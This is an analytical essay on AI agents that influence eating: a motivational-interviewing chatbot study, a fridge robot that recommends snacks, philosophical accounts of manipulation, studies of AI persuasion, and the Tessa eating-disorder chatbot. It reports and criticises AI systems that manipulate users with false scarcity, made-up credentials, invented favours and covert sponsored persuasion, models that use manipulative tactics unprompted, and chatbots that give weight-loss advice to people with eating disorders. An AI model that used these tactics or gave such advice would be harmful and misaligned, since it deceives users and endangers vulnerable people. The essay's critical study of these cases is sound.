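A counsellor's time is expensive, so researchers have started to build chatbots that use motivational interviewing. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (Bak, Quan and colleagues, 2025) describes CounselLLM, a chatbot for people who know their diet is unhealthy but haven't decided to change it. It runs on Llama 3 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. The researchers adapted the model with a long prompt rather than by retraining it. The prompt told it to act as a counsellor, explained motivational interviewing and dietary guidelines, and included 20 excerpts from real counselling sessions.

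The prompt also drew on the transtheoretical model, a theory that people change in stages. CounselLLM was for people in the "contemplation" stage, who intend to change within six months but not within the next 30 days. Counsellors often combine the theory with motivational interviewing. Miller and Rollnick see the two as related but insist that their method was never based on the theory.

Bak and colleagues first compared versions of the prompt on 27 written scenarios, such as someone who keeps grabbing sugary cereal because mornings are rushed. They counted how often each reply got the person to think about who they would be without the habit. The plain model did this about once every two replies. Telling it to act as a counsellor and explaining the theory didn't help. Adding the counselling excerpts raised the rate to about 1.5 times per reply, so examples apparently helped more than explanation.

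Two human counsellors also received the scenarios. CounselLLM asked about as many open questions and offered about as many reflections as they did, but gave more affirmations. More affirmations don't necessarily make better counselling, because an affirmation should recognise something particular, like a week of cooking without salt, and the count doesn't show whether these did.

The main experiment had about 24 participants, mostly graduates, with an average age of 28. Each had two conversations of about ten minutes, one with CounselLLM and one with the plain model, in random order, discussing a different problem with their diet each time. Before and after each conversation, they rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to make an immediate change. The ratings rose after both conversations, but significantly more after CounselLLM. The extra rise accounted for about 6% of the variation in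 the ratings, a moderate effect by the usual conventions.

Participants' knowledge of healthy eating didn't change, nor did their views of the risks, benefits and obstacles. Bak and colleagues expected this, since people considering a change mostly know the facts already. But they measured knowledge by having participants talk about the topic for two minutes and using software to count the ideas expressed per word. Someone could score well on this test by briefly listing false beliefs.

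Nobody measured what the participants ate. People often intend to eat better and then don't. In Sadoff and colleagues' experiment, for example, some shoppers swapped fruit for fattier food at the door. A rating given a minute after a friendly conversation is a particularly weak guide to what someone will eat. The researchers were also on a video call with the participants and could watch them type on a shared screen, which would have made it awkward to report no interest in vegetables.

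The comparison may also have favoured CounselLLM. Participants complained that the plain model wrote long, technical paragraphs and asked too few questions, so the difference could be due to motivational interviewing or just to shorter, friendlier replies. A better test would compare CounselLLM with a chatbot that is equally brief and warm but gives direct advice.

### Praise and sustain talk

Bak and colleagues also divided each conversation into three parts and classified participants' remarks. With the plain model, sustain talk rose from 11 remarks in the first part to 20 in the last. With CounselLLM, it fell from 4 to zero, while explicit commitments to change rose from zero to 19. CounselLLM's affirmations also rose, from 34 to 50.

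Bak and colleagues interpret this as people resolving their doubts. They may be right, and someone who had been stuck for months could be relieved to have decided. But ten minutes is a short time to lose every doubt about giving up sugar. When a chatbot praises each sign of willingness, people may just stop mentioning their doubts, which could well return when they next choose what to eat.

A home agent can easily find out which it was by asking the woman a few days later, "Last time you said you'd try popcorn on weeknights. Is that still a good idea, or were there things we didn't talk about?" If she now brings up reasons for eating crisps, they are the best information the agent has about why the plan isn't working.

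### "Sugar addiction"

Bak and colleagues worried that language models agree with people too readily, so they told CounselLLM to encourage users to consider the negative consequences of unhealthy habits. It did this significantly more often than the human counsellors, who mostly talked about what people could gain by changing. Some of its prompts appealed to feelings as well as facts. Bak and colleagues write that these prompts bring out "emotional distress" over the gap between a person's habits and values, and that this creates urgency.

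One participant told Bak and colleagues that it was "uncomfortable" when CounselLLM asked how their "sugar addiction" fitted with the sort of person they hoped to be. The participant added that the question helped them see they needed to take the problem more seriously.

Miller wants counsellors to bring out the conflict between a habit and what the person values more deeply. If the woman says she wants to be around for her grandchildren and then mentions her nightly crisps, the nurse might ask how the two fit together. Some discomfort is natural, and an agent that never caused any would not be useful.

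It's unclear from the participant's account who first used the word "addiction", and that matters. If the participant did, CounselLLM was reflecting their own description, though a careful counsellor might still have asked what they meant by it. If CounselLLM introduced the word, the question was loaded. The DSM-5, psychiatrists' main diagnostic manual, doesn't list sugar addiction, and the label may not fit someone who likes biscuits.

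The second half of the question is also stronger than it needs to be. Asking "How does this fit with the kind of person you want to be?" makes a snack a test of character. The woman's goal was only to eat less salt, and missing it one day doesn't make her a failure. For someone with an eating disorder, a question that ties food to self-worth could be dangerous, and a new user may not have told the chatbot about the disorder.

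The participant was glad of the discomfort afterwards, which counts in CounselLLM's favour, but this was one person speaking to the researchers straight after the session. An agent can get much the same benefit with less risk by first asking permission, as in "Would it help to talk about what worries you if nothing changes?" If the person agrees, the agent should use only the words and worries she has raised. Otherwise it should leave the subject alone.

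### Chatbots and behaviour

Other chatbots that use motivational interviewing have mostly addressed smoking and exercise. In 2025 Zafarullah Mahmood and colleagues tested a language model that talked to 106 smokers about quitting. A week later, the smokers' confidence that they could quit was 1.7 points higher on an 11-point scale than before the conversation. A rating taken after a week is better evidence than one taken right after the conversation, but the study had no comparison group, and higher confidence doesn't show that the smokers quit.

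*New Doc on the Block* (Karve, Calpey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on AI systems that deliver motivational interviewing. They write that important questions remain about how faithfully these systems follow the method and whether they change what people do.

*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) points out that GPTCoach, one of the first exercise coaches built entirely on a language model, handled only the opening session. The researchers therefore studied an exercise-coaching chatbot over a longer period, in a study designed to isolate the effect of empathy. Empathy is worth isolating because people liked CounselLLM partly for its warmth. But the study concerns exercise, and what helps people exercise may not help them resist snacks. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Shenoi, Li and colleagues,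 2026) presents its system as a proof of concept.

A home agent would be unusually well placed to measure behaviour, because it can see what the woman orders and takes from the cupboard. With her permission, it could compare the month before a conversation with the three months after. It would need to count what she eats as well as what she orders, or it would miss the crisps she buys on the way home and overestimate her progress. Results from one household can't prove that the method works in general, but they can show her whether talking about salt is helping her.

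### Motivational interviewing at home

If the woman wants this kind of help, ten at night is a bad time for it. She's tired, and she'd have to sit through an interview to get the crisps she asked for. The agent should bring the crisps and either offer the conversation for another time, such as Sunday afternoon, or wait until she asks for it.

The agent also shouldn't hold the conversation too often. Miller and Rollnick describe a typical course as one or two sessions. A nurse has other patients, but an agent could draw out change talk every day for years. Even if each conversation were gentle and respectful, together they would keep her working on her diet long after she would have dropped the subject. Two sessions and a check a month later would be plenty to start with, and she can always ask for more.

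The agent's memory also makes it easy to pressure a user with her own words. A nurse may forget most of what a patient said in January, but the agent can repeat it word for word: "You told me you didn't want to end up like your father." She said this to explain herself, and the agent should not use it against her when she wants a snack. It should bring up her father only if she does. It should also keep a summary that she can read and correct, with her reasons for eating crisps next to her reasons for cutting down.

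## A refrigerator robot that recommends snacks

A robot in a fridge has little time to talk to someone about snacks, because people keep the door open for only about seven seconds on average, while a counsellor gets at least ten minutes. In *Relational Appliances*, Bickmore, Arjmand and Terzioglu (2026) tested what such a robot could do by putting a life-size talking head called NOM (Nutrition Optimization Module) inside a fridge. It had an animated face and could turn to look at a person or a pot of yogurt.

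### Five trips to the fridge

The fridge stood in a furnished flat that Northeastern University uses for research. Each of the 21 participants watched half an hour of comedy clips there. Five times, the clips stopped and the screen showed an instruction to get a snack, with a two-minute countdown. Participants had to fetch exactly one snack but didn't have to eat it. Seven of the snacks had a good Nutri-Score, a nutrient score from A to E, and seven had a bad one.

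A research assistant watched through three cameras and triggered everything the robot said, though participants believed it worked by itself. On each trip, the robot recommended a healthy snack to 13 of the participants and gave the other eight participants facts and stories about fridges. After each choice, it invited them to chat. They accepted on about nine trips in ten, so the door stayed open for around 45 seconds.

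People followed the robot's recommendations on 54.9% of trips. Bickmore and colleagues estimated from the small-talk group that people would have picked the recommended snack 21.3% of the time without the recommendation. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005).

It is less clear that people snacked more healthily. Those who got recommendations took a healthy snack on 73.1% of trips, compared with 56.3% in the other group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People can also follow a recommendation without eating any better, for example by taking the recommended water instead of the fruit they were about to pick.

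Recommendations also made people choose faster, in 14.3 seconds on average against 21.4 for the small-talk group. One participant, who hated standing at the fridge wondering what to eat, said the robot "reduces a lot of mental effort". But people may also have chosen faster because they thought less about what they wanted.

Bickmore and colleagues also report that people who cared least about healthy eating followed the robot most often (r = −0.48, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). If so, the robot most influenced people who hadn't set themselves the goal, which is closer to paternalism than to help. But the evidence is thin. The reported p-value of 0.03 is consistent with a calculation on all 21 participants, eight of whom had no recommendations to follow. With only the other 13, the same correlation would give a p-value of about 0.10. Participants also rated the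 importance of a healthy diet at 8.4 out of 10 on average, so those who cared least may still have cared a fair amount.

Nearly all the participants were students, and their average age was 25. They used the robot for only half an hour, while it was still new to them. Nobody knows whether they would follow its recommendations after weeks of use. They also had to take a snack every few minutes, so anyone who wasn't hungry couldn't make the healthiest choice, which was to take nothing.

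The study also had no group that heard a plain recommendation, such as "There's fresh fruit on the top shelf." This matters ethically because the results can't show whether the robot's persuasive wording achieved anything a plain sentence wouldn't have.

### What the robot said

The robot had a different line for each snack, and two for fruit:

- Yogurt: "We're going to run out of yogurt soon!"
- Overnight oats: it called itself "your certified nutrition robot" and said, "Their protein profile fits your needs right now."
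- Sparkling water: "I pre-chilled it just for you."
- Fruit: "The other volunteers I've worked with all chose fruit."
- Fruit again: "I love how you take care of yourself."

Each line uses a persuasion tactic that the psychologist Robert Cialdini made famous in the 1980s. In order, the tactics are scarcity, authority, reciprocity (people return favours), social proof (people copy others) and liking. Bickmore and colleagues describe the result as a nudge. But unlike a nudge such as putting fruit at eye level, most of these lines make claims that can be false.

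### What makes influence manipulative?

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases that cause trouble for most of them.

On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. This would include subliminal advertising, if it worked, but not guilt trips, whose targets may think about them for days. Widening the account to cover every influence that isn't a good reason would include too much. Someone who dresses up for a first date is trying to make an impression that reveals little about what they're usually like, but hardly anyone would call that manipulation.

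Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them, for example by causing a false belief, an excessive fear, or attention to something that doesn't matter. This account fits Iago, who convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone, because nagging needn't trick anyone.

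The teenager fits a third account, which defines manipulation as pressure that makes refusing unpleasant but not impossible. But Iago puts no pressure on Othello when he plants a handkerchief for him to find. Most philosophers who discuss pressure therefore say only that some manipulation works this way. In 2025 Noggle tried to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that all manipulation leads people into mistakes. Trickery gives them faulty beliefs or feelings, and pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement. But a parent who buys the phone may be following their better judgement, having sensibly decided that a quiet house is worth the money.

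In their work on online manipulation, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. It typically exploits a weakness in how people make decisions. This definition fits software that learns when someone is tired, but it fits peer pressure poorly, because a teenager whose friends are all holding out cigarettes can hardly miss the pressure.

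Cass Sunstein has suggested that influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This makes manipulation a matter of degree, which seems right. But a photograph of a car crash in a campaign against texting while driving invites little deliberation, and it doesn't seem manipulative if the fear it causes fits the danger. In a 2025 book, Sunstein doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept of manipulation precisely, but he thinks an approximate definition is enough to support the legal right he wants against certain forms of it.

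Many of these accounts assume that the manipulator has intentions. They can apply to this robot, because people wrote its lines to change what others ate. They are harder to apply to a home agent that learns by trial and error. It might learn that people eat yogurt when it says supplies are short, although nobody decided to lie. The philosopher Michael Klenk's account covers this case better than most. He holds that influence is manipulative when the influencer disregards whether the method shows people real reasons. A company disregards this when it trains an agent only to get people to accept its suggestions.

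### Was any of it true?

The yogurt line was probably false. Only one person at a time was taking food from the fridge, and she could take one snack per trip, so the yogurt was unlikely to run out before she wanted some. Under the trickery account, the line is manipulative because it creates a false belief and unwarranted urgency. It is less clearly manipulative under the hidden-influence account, since she could count the pots. An honest robot would say, "There's yogurt on the middle shelf." If only one pot is left, it could tell her without rushing her by saying, "That's the last yogurt, but I can order more."

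Bickmore and colleagues mention no certificate that would make NOM a "certified nutrition robot". They also wrote the line about her "needs" before the robot had met her. A user can reasonably defer to a dietitian, who has training and can ask questions. A made-up credential invites the same trust without justifying it, and it discourages her from thinking the choice through, which is what Sunstein objects to. The robot could say, "The overnight oats have a good nutrition grade." If she has asked for more protein, it could tell her how much protein they contain.

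A fridge chills everything inside it, so the water wasn't cold "just for you". Presenting this as a favour makes the user feel that she owes something. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation lists doing someone a small favour before making a request as a manipulative tactic. A real favour could create more pressure than an invented one, because she would have no grounds for dismissing it. With a bottle of water the pressure is tiny either way, but the invented favour is still a trick. The robot could instead say, "There's cold sparkling water if you're thirsty."

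The line about other volunteers can't have been true for the first volunteer, and it was unlikely to be true later, since people followed the robot's recommendations on little more than half of their trips. On the pressure account, it would be mildly manipulative even if true, because it makes her the odd one out if she takes the crisps. From a real figure, such as "six of the last ten people took fruit", she could infer that the fruit is probably nice, but not whether it suits her. At home there are no other volunteers, and "The pears are ripe today" is a better reason to eat one.

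"I love how you take care of yourself" is harder to check, because the robot had met the person minutes earlier and had seen only a few snack choices. A nurse trained in motivational interviewing praises people for something they have done, but the robot could pay this compliment to anybody. The compliment also makes it awkward to turn down the fruit, since the person would then seem not to deserve the praise. If the robot said it to the woman with high blood pressure as she reached for the crisps, she might well take it as sarcasm. It could instead say, "You wanted less salt, and fruit has hardly any."

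Bickmore and colleagues cut explanation and politeness from the script because people close the refrigerator door quickly. But the honest lines are about as short as the originals, so lack of time doesn't excuse the tricks.

A robot can steer people without speaking. One participant in the small-talk group said of the robot's gaze, "it was looking at yogurt, so I thought, should I eat yogurt?" Others felt watched, and some felt mildly guilty when they ignored its advice, although the robot never scolded anyone. A designer who wants to avoid steering people through the robot's gaze could have it look at the person instead of the food.

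### How persuasive is conversational AI?

The robot repeated a few prepared lines, while a language model can write a new one for every visit. There is still little good evidence on how well this works for food choices. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven studies to combine, and they measured different outcomes, including attitudes, intentions and whether people complied.

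Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, tested something similar to the line about other volunteers. In their experiment, 480 people in Japan chatted with an AI that argued for healthier eating habits. For three-quarters of them, a second AI called Yuu joined as a fellow listener and began by raising doubts. In some groups, Yuu started to agree in the third exchange, and people's acceptance of the argument rose sharply when it did. Their reported attitudes shifted more if they had made small talk with Yuu first.

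The software staged Yuu's change of heart by switching Yuu's instructions at that moment. The staging may have added little. People who saw Yuu persuaded after small talk changed their attitudes more than people who saw it stay sceptical, but not significantly more than people who talked to the persuader alone. The clearest finding is that a sceptical companion makes persuasion harder. To measure attitudes, the study asked people beforehand what they usually did about meals and afterwards what they would like to do, so some of the measured change may just be the usual gap between habits and wishes.

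A chat with an AI can change what people believe about a food without changing how much they like it. In *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, 101 people talked briefly with ChatGPT-4o. Afterwards they were less committed to eating meat and less inclined to call it natural or necessary, but they found it just as "nice" as before. The study compared the same people before and after the chat, with no control group, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

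The best evidence of changed behaviour comes from vaccination. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports a trial of 2,671 parents of girls at Chinese middle schools. After two weeks, 7.1% of parents offered the chatbot had got their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of those who got usual care. That is a large relative increase, but more than nine in ten parents offered the chatbot had done neither. A parent also has to arrange a vaccination only a few times, while someone who wants to eat less salt has to make that choice every evening.

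*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studies tactics like the robot's. It reports nine experiments run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. Its list of manipulative tactics includes false urgency or scarcity and pressure to conform, which would cover the robot's lines about the yogurt and the other volunteers.

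In the health experiments, people chose between two invented food supplements. Some talked to a model told to push one supplement using manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model with the same goal but told not to deceive, and the rest read cards that favoured one supplement. The model told to manipulate got more people to switch sides than the cards did, but neither model got significantly more people to give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Manipulation worked less well here than in the experiments on finance and public policy.

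That is only partly reassuring. The cards quoted invented reviews from other users, which Akbulut and colleagues suspect made them unusually convincing, so the model may have looked weak partly by comparison. The researchers counted tactics only in the conversations about public policy, where the model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when it wasn't. So a home agent told only to get someone to eat fruit might try guilt without being asked to. The guilt might not work either, because people changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear.

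AI can be much more persuasive when people have no strong view about what to pick. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 Americans choose an e-book they expected to receive. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. They used five leading models of the time to persuade participants, and the results were similar across models.

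| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

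The accuracy figures include people who noticed no promotion as zeros. Moving from search results to a chatbot's list made no significant difference, so nearly all of the effect came from what the chatbot said. The labels didn't significantly reduce the effect.

Sponsored books did best in conversations where the chatbot attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. This was a correlation, but it suggests a form of steering that would be hard to notice in a kitchen. A robot could describe the pears warmly and truthfully and say only "there are also crisps". The trickery account still gives grounds for objecting, because the robot is directing her attention to make one option look worse than she would otherwise find it. An honest robot would have to describe both snacks with the same care, or describe neither.

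### Does it matter that people liked the robot?

People liked NOM. They rated it 6.2 out of 7 for liking, 5.5 for trust and only 2.1 for being annoying. Of 17 people asked whether they would want it in their own fridge, 13 said yes, one said no and three weren't sure.

The 17 participants who liked the robot didn't necessarily approve of how it persuaded people. At least four of them must have been in the small-talk group, because only 13 participants heard any recommendations. The two groups also felt about equally close to the robot, so people seem to have enjoyed its company whether or not it talked about food. Bickmore and colleagues had chosen its face and voice by having 136 people rate 26 combinations. Likeability is also one of the persuasion tactics on Cialdini's list, so the fact that people liked the robot can't show that its tactics were acceptable.

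People who got recommendations rated the robot as more useful than those who didn't (5.7 against 4.0 out of 7), which is some evidence that they valued the advice itself. But they gave their ratings and interviews before they learned that a person had been controlling the robot. Their answers would have been much more informative if an interviewer had afterwards told them that nobody had certified the robot and that the other volunteers hadn't all chosen fruit, then asked again whether they wanted one at home.

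Salvi and colleagues did ask again after revealing what they had done. Before the reveal, about a third of people in every group kept their book instead of taking a dollar, including people the chatbot had persuaded. After it, the share fell by about five percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and hardly at all in the search group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people.

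They may be right, though most people in every group preferred the dollar. But even genuine conviction wouldn't justify the persuasion. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so the same chatbots would presumably have made people just as convinced about a different set. If people stand by whatever they were steered towards, their conviction is little evidence that the steering was good for them. The same problem arose with the soup company that got customers used to more salt.

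Philosophers run into this problem when they try to define autonomy. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, contrast two families of views. The first, which includes Frankfurt's, counts a choice as someone's own if it comes from motives she identifies with. These views have trouble with manipulation, because a skilful manipulator can supply the motives. The second requires that she be able to recognise and respond to the relevant reasons. Someone who takes yogurt because of an invented shortage is responding to a reason that doesn't exist, even if yogurt is good for her and she enjoys it.

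People can also be grateful for a result but object to how it came about. If a friend falsely tells the woman that the shop has sold out of crisps, she may be pleased the next morning that she didn't eat any, but she may also trust the friend less.

The strongest case for well-meant manipulation involves much higher stakes than a snack choice. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. Many people would say he did the right thing because he helped her carry out her own decision, but an honest way would have been better. The philosopher Massimo Renzo adds that manipulating someone towards her own goal still imposes on her, because she isn't free to decide whether to pursue it. A refrigerator robot faces no such emergency and can always be honest with the user.

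The woman's gratitude is more useful for deciding what the robot may do next. If she knows exactly what it said and why, and asks it to carry on, she has given it permission to do the same tomorrow evening. That doesn't make yesterday's trick acceptable, because she hadn't agreed to it then.

She could even agree to a trick in advance, by telling the agent, "If I ask for crisps after nine, say we've run out." This standing instruction removes much of the objection to lying to her, but it is still a poor arrangement. She would no longer know whether to believe the agent about what is in the cupboard, and if her husband asked for crisps in front of her, it would have to lie to him too. She would do better to have it keep the crisps in a lidded box, stop mentioning them in the evening, and tell her where they are if she asks.

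## The eating disorder chatbot that gave weight-loss advice

In October 2022 an American chatbot called Tessa, whose purpose was to help prevent eating disorders, told a user to find a healthy snack she liked and, when hungry between meals, to "go for that instead of an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Suggesting fruit instead of crisps is probably harmless for the woman who wants less salt, but many people with an eating disorder already keep a long list of foods they are afraid to eat.

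The user, Monika Ostroff, ran an eating disorders charity in Massachusetts. She complained to the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the nonprofit that offered Tessa, and the line about chips quickly disappeared, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

### What Tessa told people

Seven months later Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It mentioned "healthy eating habits", and when she asked for details, it told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat at most 2,000 calories a day, and 500 to 1,000 fewer than she burned. It also suggested regular weigh-ins and measuring her body fat with calipers, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*. Gizmodo reported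 that, by Maxwell's account, Tessa gave this advice even after she had told it about her eating disorder.

NEDA took Tessa down less than a day after receiving the screenshots. It said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023) that Tessa "may have given information that was harmful". NEDA was also about to close its helpline, which people had staffed for more than 20 years. Fortune reported that Tessa would replace the staff, but NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said the two decisions were separate.

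Public health websites give the same advice to lose one to two pounds a week, and Maxwell accepted that it might sound benign to most people.

### How a scripted program came to say it

A team led by the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft built the original Tessa. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, describe it as a rule-based program for women at risk, so it could only choose from replies people had written in advance. It held eight ten-minute conversations, mostly about body image.

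Fitzsimmons-Craft's team tested this version in a trial with 700 young women at high risk and put half of them on a waiting list. After six months, the women who had used Tessa worried less about their weight and shape than those on the waiting list. The effect was small (d of about 0.2), and comparing Tessa with a waiting list can't show whether another friendly program would have done as well. The trial tested prevention, so it also couldn't show that Tessa was suitable for someone who already had an eating disorder.

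Cass, the company that ran Tessa, then changed the chatbot. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, told reporters that a "systems upgrade" in 2022 had added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said nobody had told NEDA and that it would have refused.

Rauws also said the line about chips came from the prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team wrote it. If Rauws is right, a script offers little protection unless someone who understands eating disorders has checked every line. The evidence from the trial stopped applying once the program changed. A home agent's maker may update its model several times a year, and would need to repeat any safety tests each time.

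### What newer chatbots miss

Current models can recognise an eating disorder when someone describes one and asks what is wrong. *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition* (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.4 a description of a person who was severely restricting food. The model identified a possible eating disorder in every answer when the person's weight was low or average, and in 90% of answers when it was higher. In earlier research, clinicians did so 47% of the time when the weight was low, 21% when it was average and 16% when it was higher.

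But people usually ask a chatbot how to lose weight rather than describe their symptoms so neatly. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) put 97 real questions from an online eating disorder forum to three recent open-weight models. A typical question asked how to lose 20 pounds in a month and mentioned "UGW", forum shorthand for ultimate goal weight. The researchers, including Fitzsimmons-Craft, scored the safety of each answer from 0 to 100. Scores rose by 10 to 14 points when a short profile of the user mentioned an eating disorder. So the models could give safer answers, but often didn't when they had only the question.

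The models were also less careful with heavier people. Answers to users with a low body mass index (BMI) scored about 15 points higher for two models and 25 points higher for the third. Some of that gap is reasonable because the low-BMI profiles also included a low target BMI, which is a warning sign. But people can be dangerously ill with an eating disorder at any weight. Another AI model graded the answers, and a clinician who checked a sample found that the grader underestimated risk more often than it overestimated risk, so the true scores may be lower.

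Even ordinary questions about food can get answers that would harm someone vulnerable. *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models from 2024 with questions such as what to eat today. A clinician on the team rated about 30% of the advice from two of the models as unsafe, and 4% from the third. Each model gave only about 23 answers, so the 4% was a single answer.

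Larger commercial chatbots have had trouble with eating disorders too. The company mpathic tested six leading models in long conversations that clinicians had designed. All six did worse on eating disorders than on suicide risk, and they missed signs that users had presented as discipline or fitness, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). mpathic earns money by advising AI companies on such problems, and newer models have come out since the test. In *Artificial Intelligence and mental health* (2026), Medvedeva, Boyko and colleagues told five chatbots that a user weighed 53 kg, felt fat and wanted to live on 500 calories a day. All five supplied the diet after warning about losing weight too fast.

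*The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* (Linardon, 2026) describes a more encouraging trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health treatment. Over eight weeks, concerns about weight fell more among people using Therabot than among those on a waiting list. Some participants were at high risk of an eating disorder.

### When the goal is part of the illness

A person's calm, considered goal is usually a better guide than a craving, but an eating disorder can reverse this. In Frankfurt's terms, someone with anorexia may want to eat and also want not to act on that desire. An agent that helped them resist eating would serve their considered goal while they starved.

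In *Private Yet Social*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 26 people with eating disorders a chatbot for ten days. The chatbot worked from a plan that each person had written. One participant's goal was to live healthily "by eating small portions of healthy food" without bingeing or purging. The researchers asked for a revision, and the participant removed the part about small portions. The chatbot still gave some inappropriate replies, and none of the participants questioned them, although the researchers had warned everyone that it could make mistakes. An agent therefore can't rely on its user to notice when its advice is bad for them.

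A goal about food can still be reasonable. The woman with high blood pressure has a medical reason to eat less salt, and her goal has a sensible stopping point. Winecoff and Klyman interviewed 15 experts for *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025) and note that people with eating disorders often lower their goal weight as they lose weight. If a user lowers her target weight each time she reaches it, the agent should stop helping her lose weight.

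### Healthier for whom?

One of those experts, the psychologist Brittany Matheson, pointed out that a doughnut may be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia.

Other people need exceptions too. Suppose an 84-year-old man has lost five kilos since his wife died. He needs calories and protein, so full-fat yogurt is better for him than low-fat, and cake at tea is better than nothing. European guidelines on nutrition in old age warn against diets that might make someone like him eat less. A pregnant woman should avoid liver because it is very high in vitamin A. Someone with advanced kidney disease may have to limit lentils and nuts because they contain a lot of potassium, and a potassium-based salt substitute would be dangerous for the same person.

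The right answer can even change within an hour. A man with diabetes who takes insulin may usually want to avoid orange juice. But if his blood sugar drops too low, he needs something like juice at once, and an agent that offered unsalted nuts instead could endanger him.

### What a nutrient score leaves out

A nutrient score can't make any of these distinctions, because it describes the food and not the person eating it. Different scores also rate the same food differently. The Ofcom model, which the grocery swap trial used, rates nearly all foods by the same rules per 100 grams. Olive oil gets the maximum penalties for calories and saturated fat, and has almost no protein or fibre to offset these. It scores about 30 on the trial's scale of 1 to 100, well below the crisps at 52.

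Nutri-Score grew out of the same model, but it has separate rules for fats and oils. These depend partly on the share of fat that is saturated, which is only about a seventh in olive oil. The current version gives olive oil a B, its second-best grade.

Nutri-Score's rules help someone choose between olive oil and butter, while Ofcom's are for regulating adverts. Neither system accounts for the fact that people eat oil by the spoonful and crisps by the bag. An agent that ranked all the food in a kitchen by the Ofcom score would rate crisps as healthier than the olive oil on a salad.

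### Do calorie counts and comments about weight cause harm?

In 2017 Cheri Levinson and colleagues asked 105 people with eating disorders about MyFitnessPal, a calorie-tracking app. About three-quarters had used it, and 73% of those users thought it had contributed to their disorder. They may be right, but people who are already becoming ill are more likely to download a calorie counter.

In 2021, Samantha Hahn and colleagues tested the question directly by randomly assigning 200 female students either to track their food with the same app for about a month or not to track it. Tracking had no detectable effect on their eating disorder risk or their mental health. But the researchers had chosen women at low risk, and a month is short. Both results would make sense if tracking is harmless for most people and harmful to a minority.

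The evidence on comments about weight is similar. In a long American study, girls whose family or friends called them too fat at 14 reported more disordered eating over the next five years. A doctor's offer of help seems different. In 2016 Paul Aveyard and colleagues reported a trial of 1,882 patients with obesity who had come to see their doctor about something else. The doctor spent about 30 seconds either offering a place on a free weight-loss programme or advising the patient to lose weight. Four in five patients found the conversation appropriate and helpful, and fewer than 1% found it inappropriate and unhelpful. After a year, patients offered the programme had lost an average of 2.4 kg, compared with 1.0 kg in the other group. The trial wasn't designed to detect eating disorders, but it suggests that many of these patients would have missed help they wanted if their doctor had said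 nothing.

### What the agent can ask

The agent could ask new users whether they have an eating disorder, but most people who have one would probably say no. Linardon notes that most people with eating disorders go undetected and untreated. In a 2018 survey of American students by Kendrin Sonneville and Sarah Lipson, only about one in ten students with symptoms had received a diagnosis, and fewer than a third thought they needed treatment.

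A screening questionnaire would find more users with eating disorders. The best-known one, SCOFF, has five questions and flags about 84% of adults with an eating disorder, but also about 20% of those without one. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 users have an eating disorder. SCOFF would flag 42 of them and 190 other people, so more than four in five of those flagged wouldn't have one. Few users would also expect an agent that orders their groceries to ask whether they make themselves sick when they feel too full, which is one of SCOFF's questions.

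The agent can learn what it needs by asking a less personal question, such as "Is there anything I should avoid suggesting or mentioning? It could be peanuts, or calories, or anything else. You don't have to tell me why." If it asks everyone, the question doesn't single anyone out. A pregnant woman can rule out liver, and someone recovering from bulimia can rule out all talk of weight, without having to tell anyone else in the house why.

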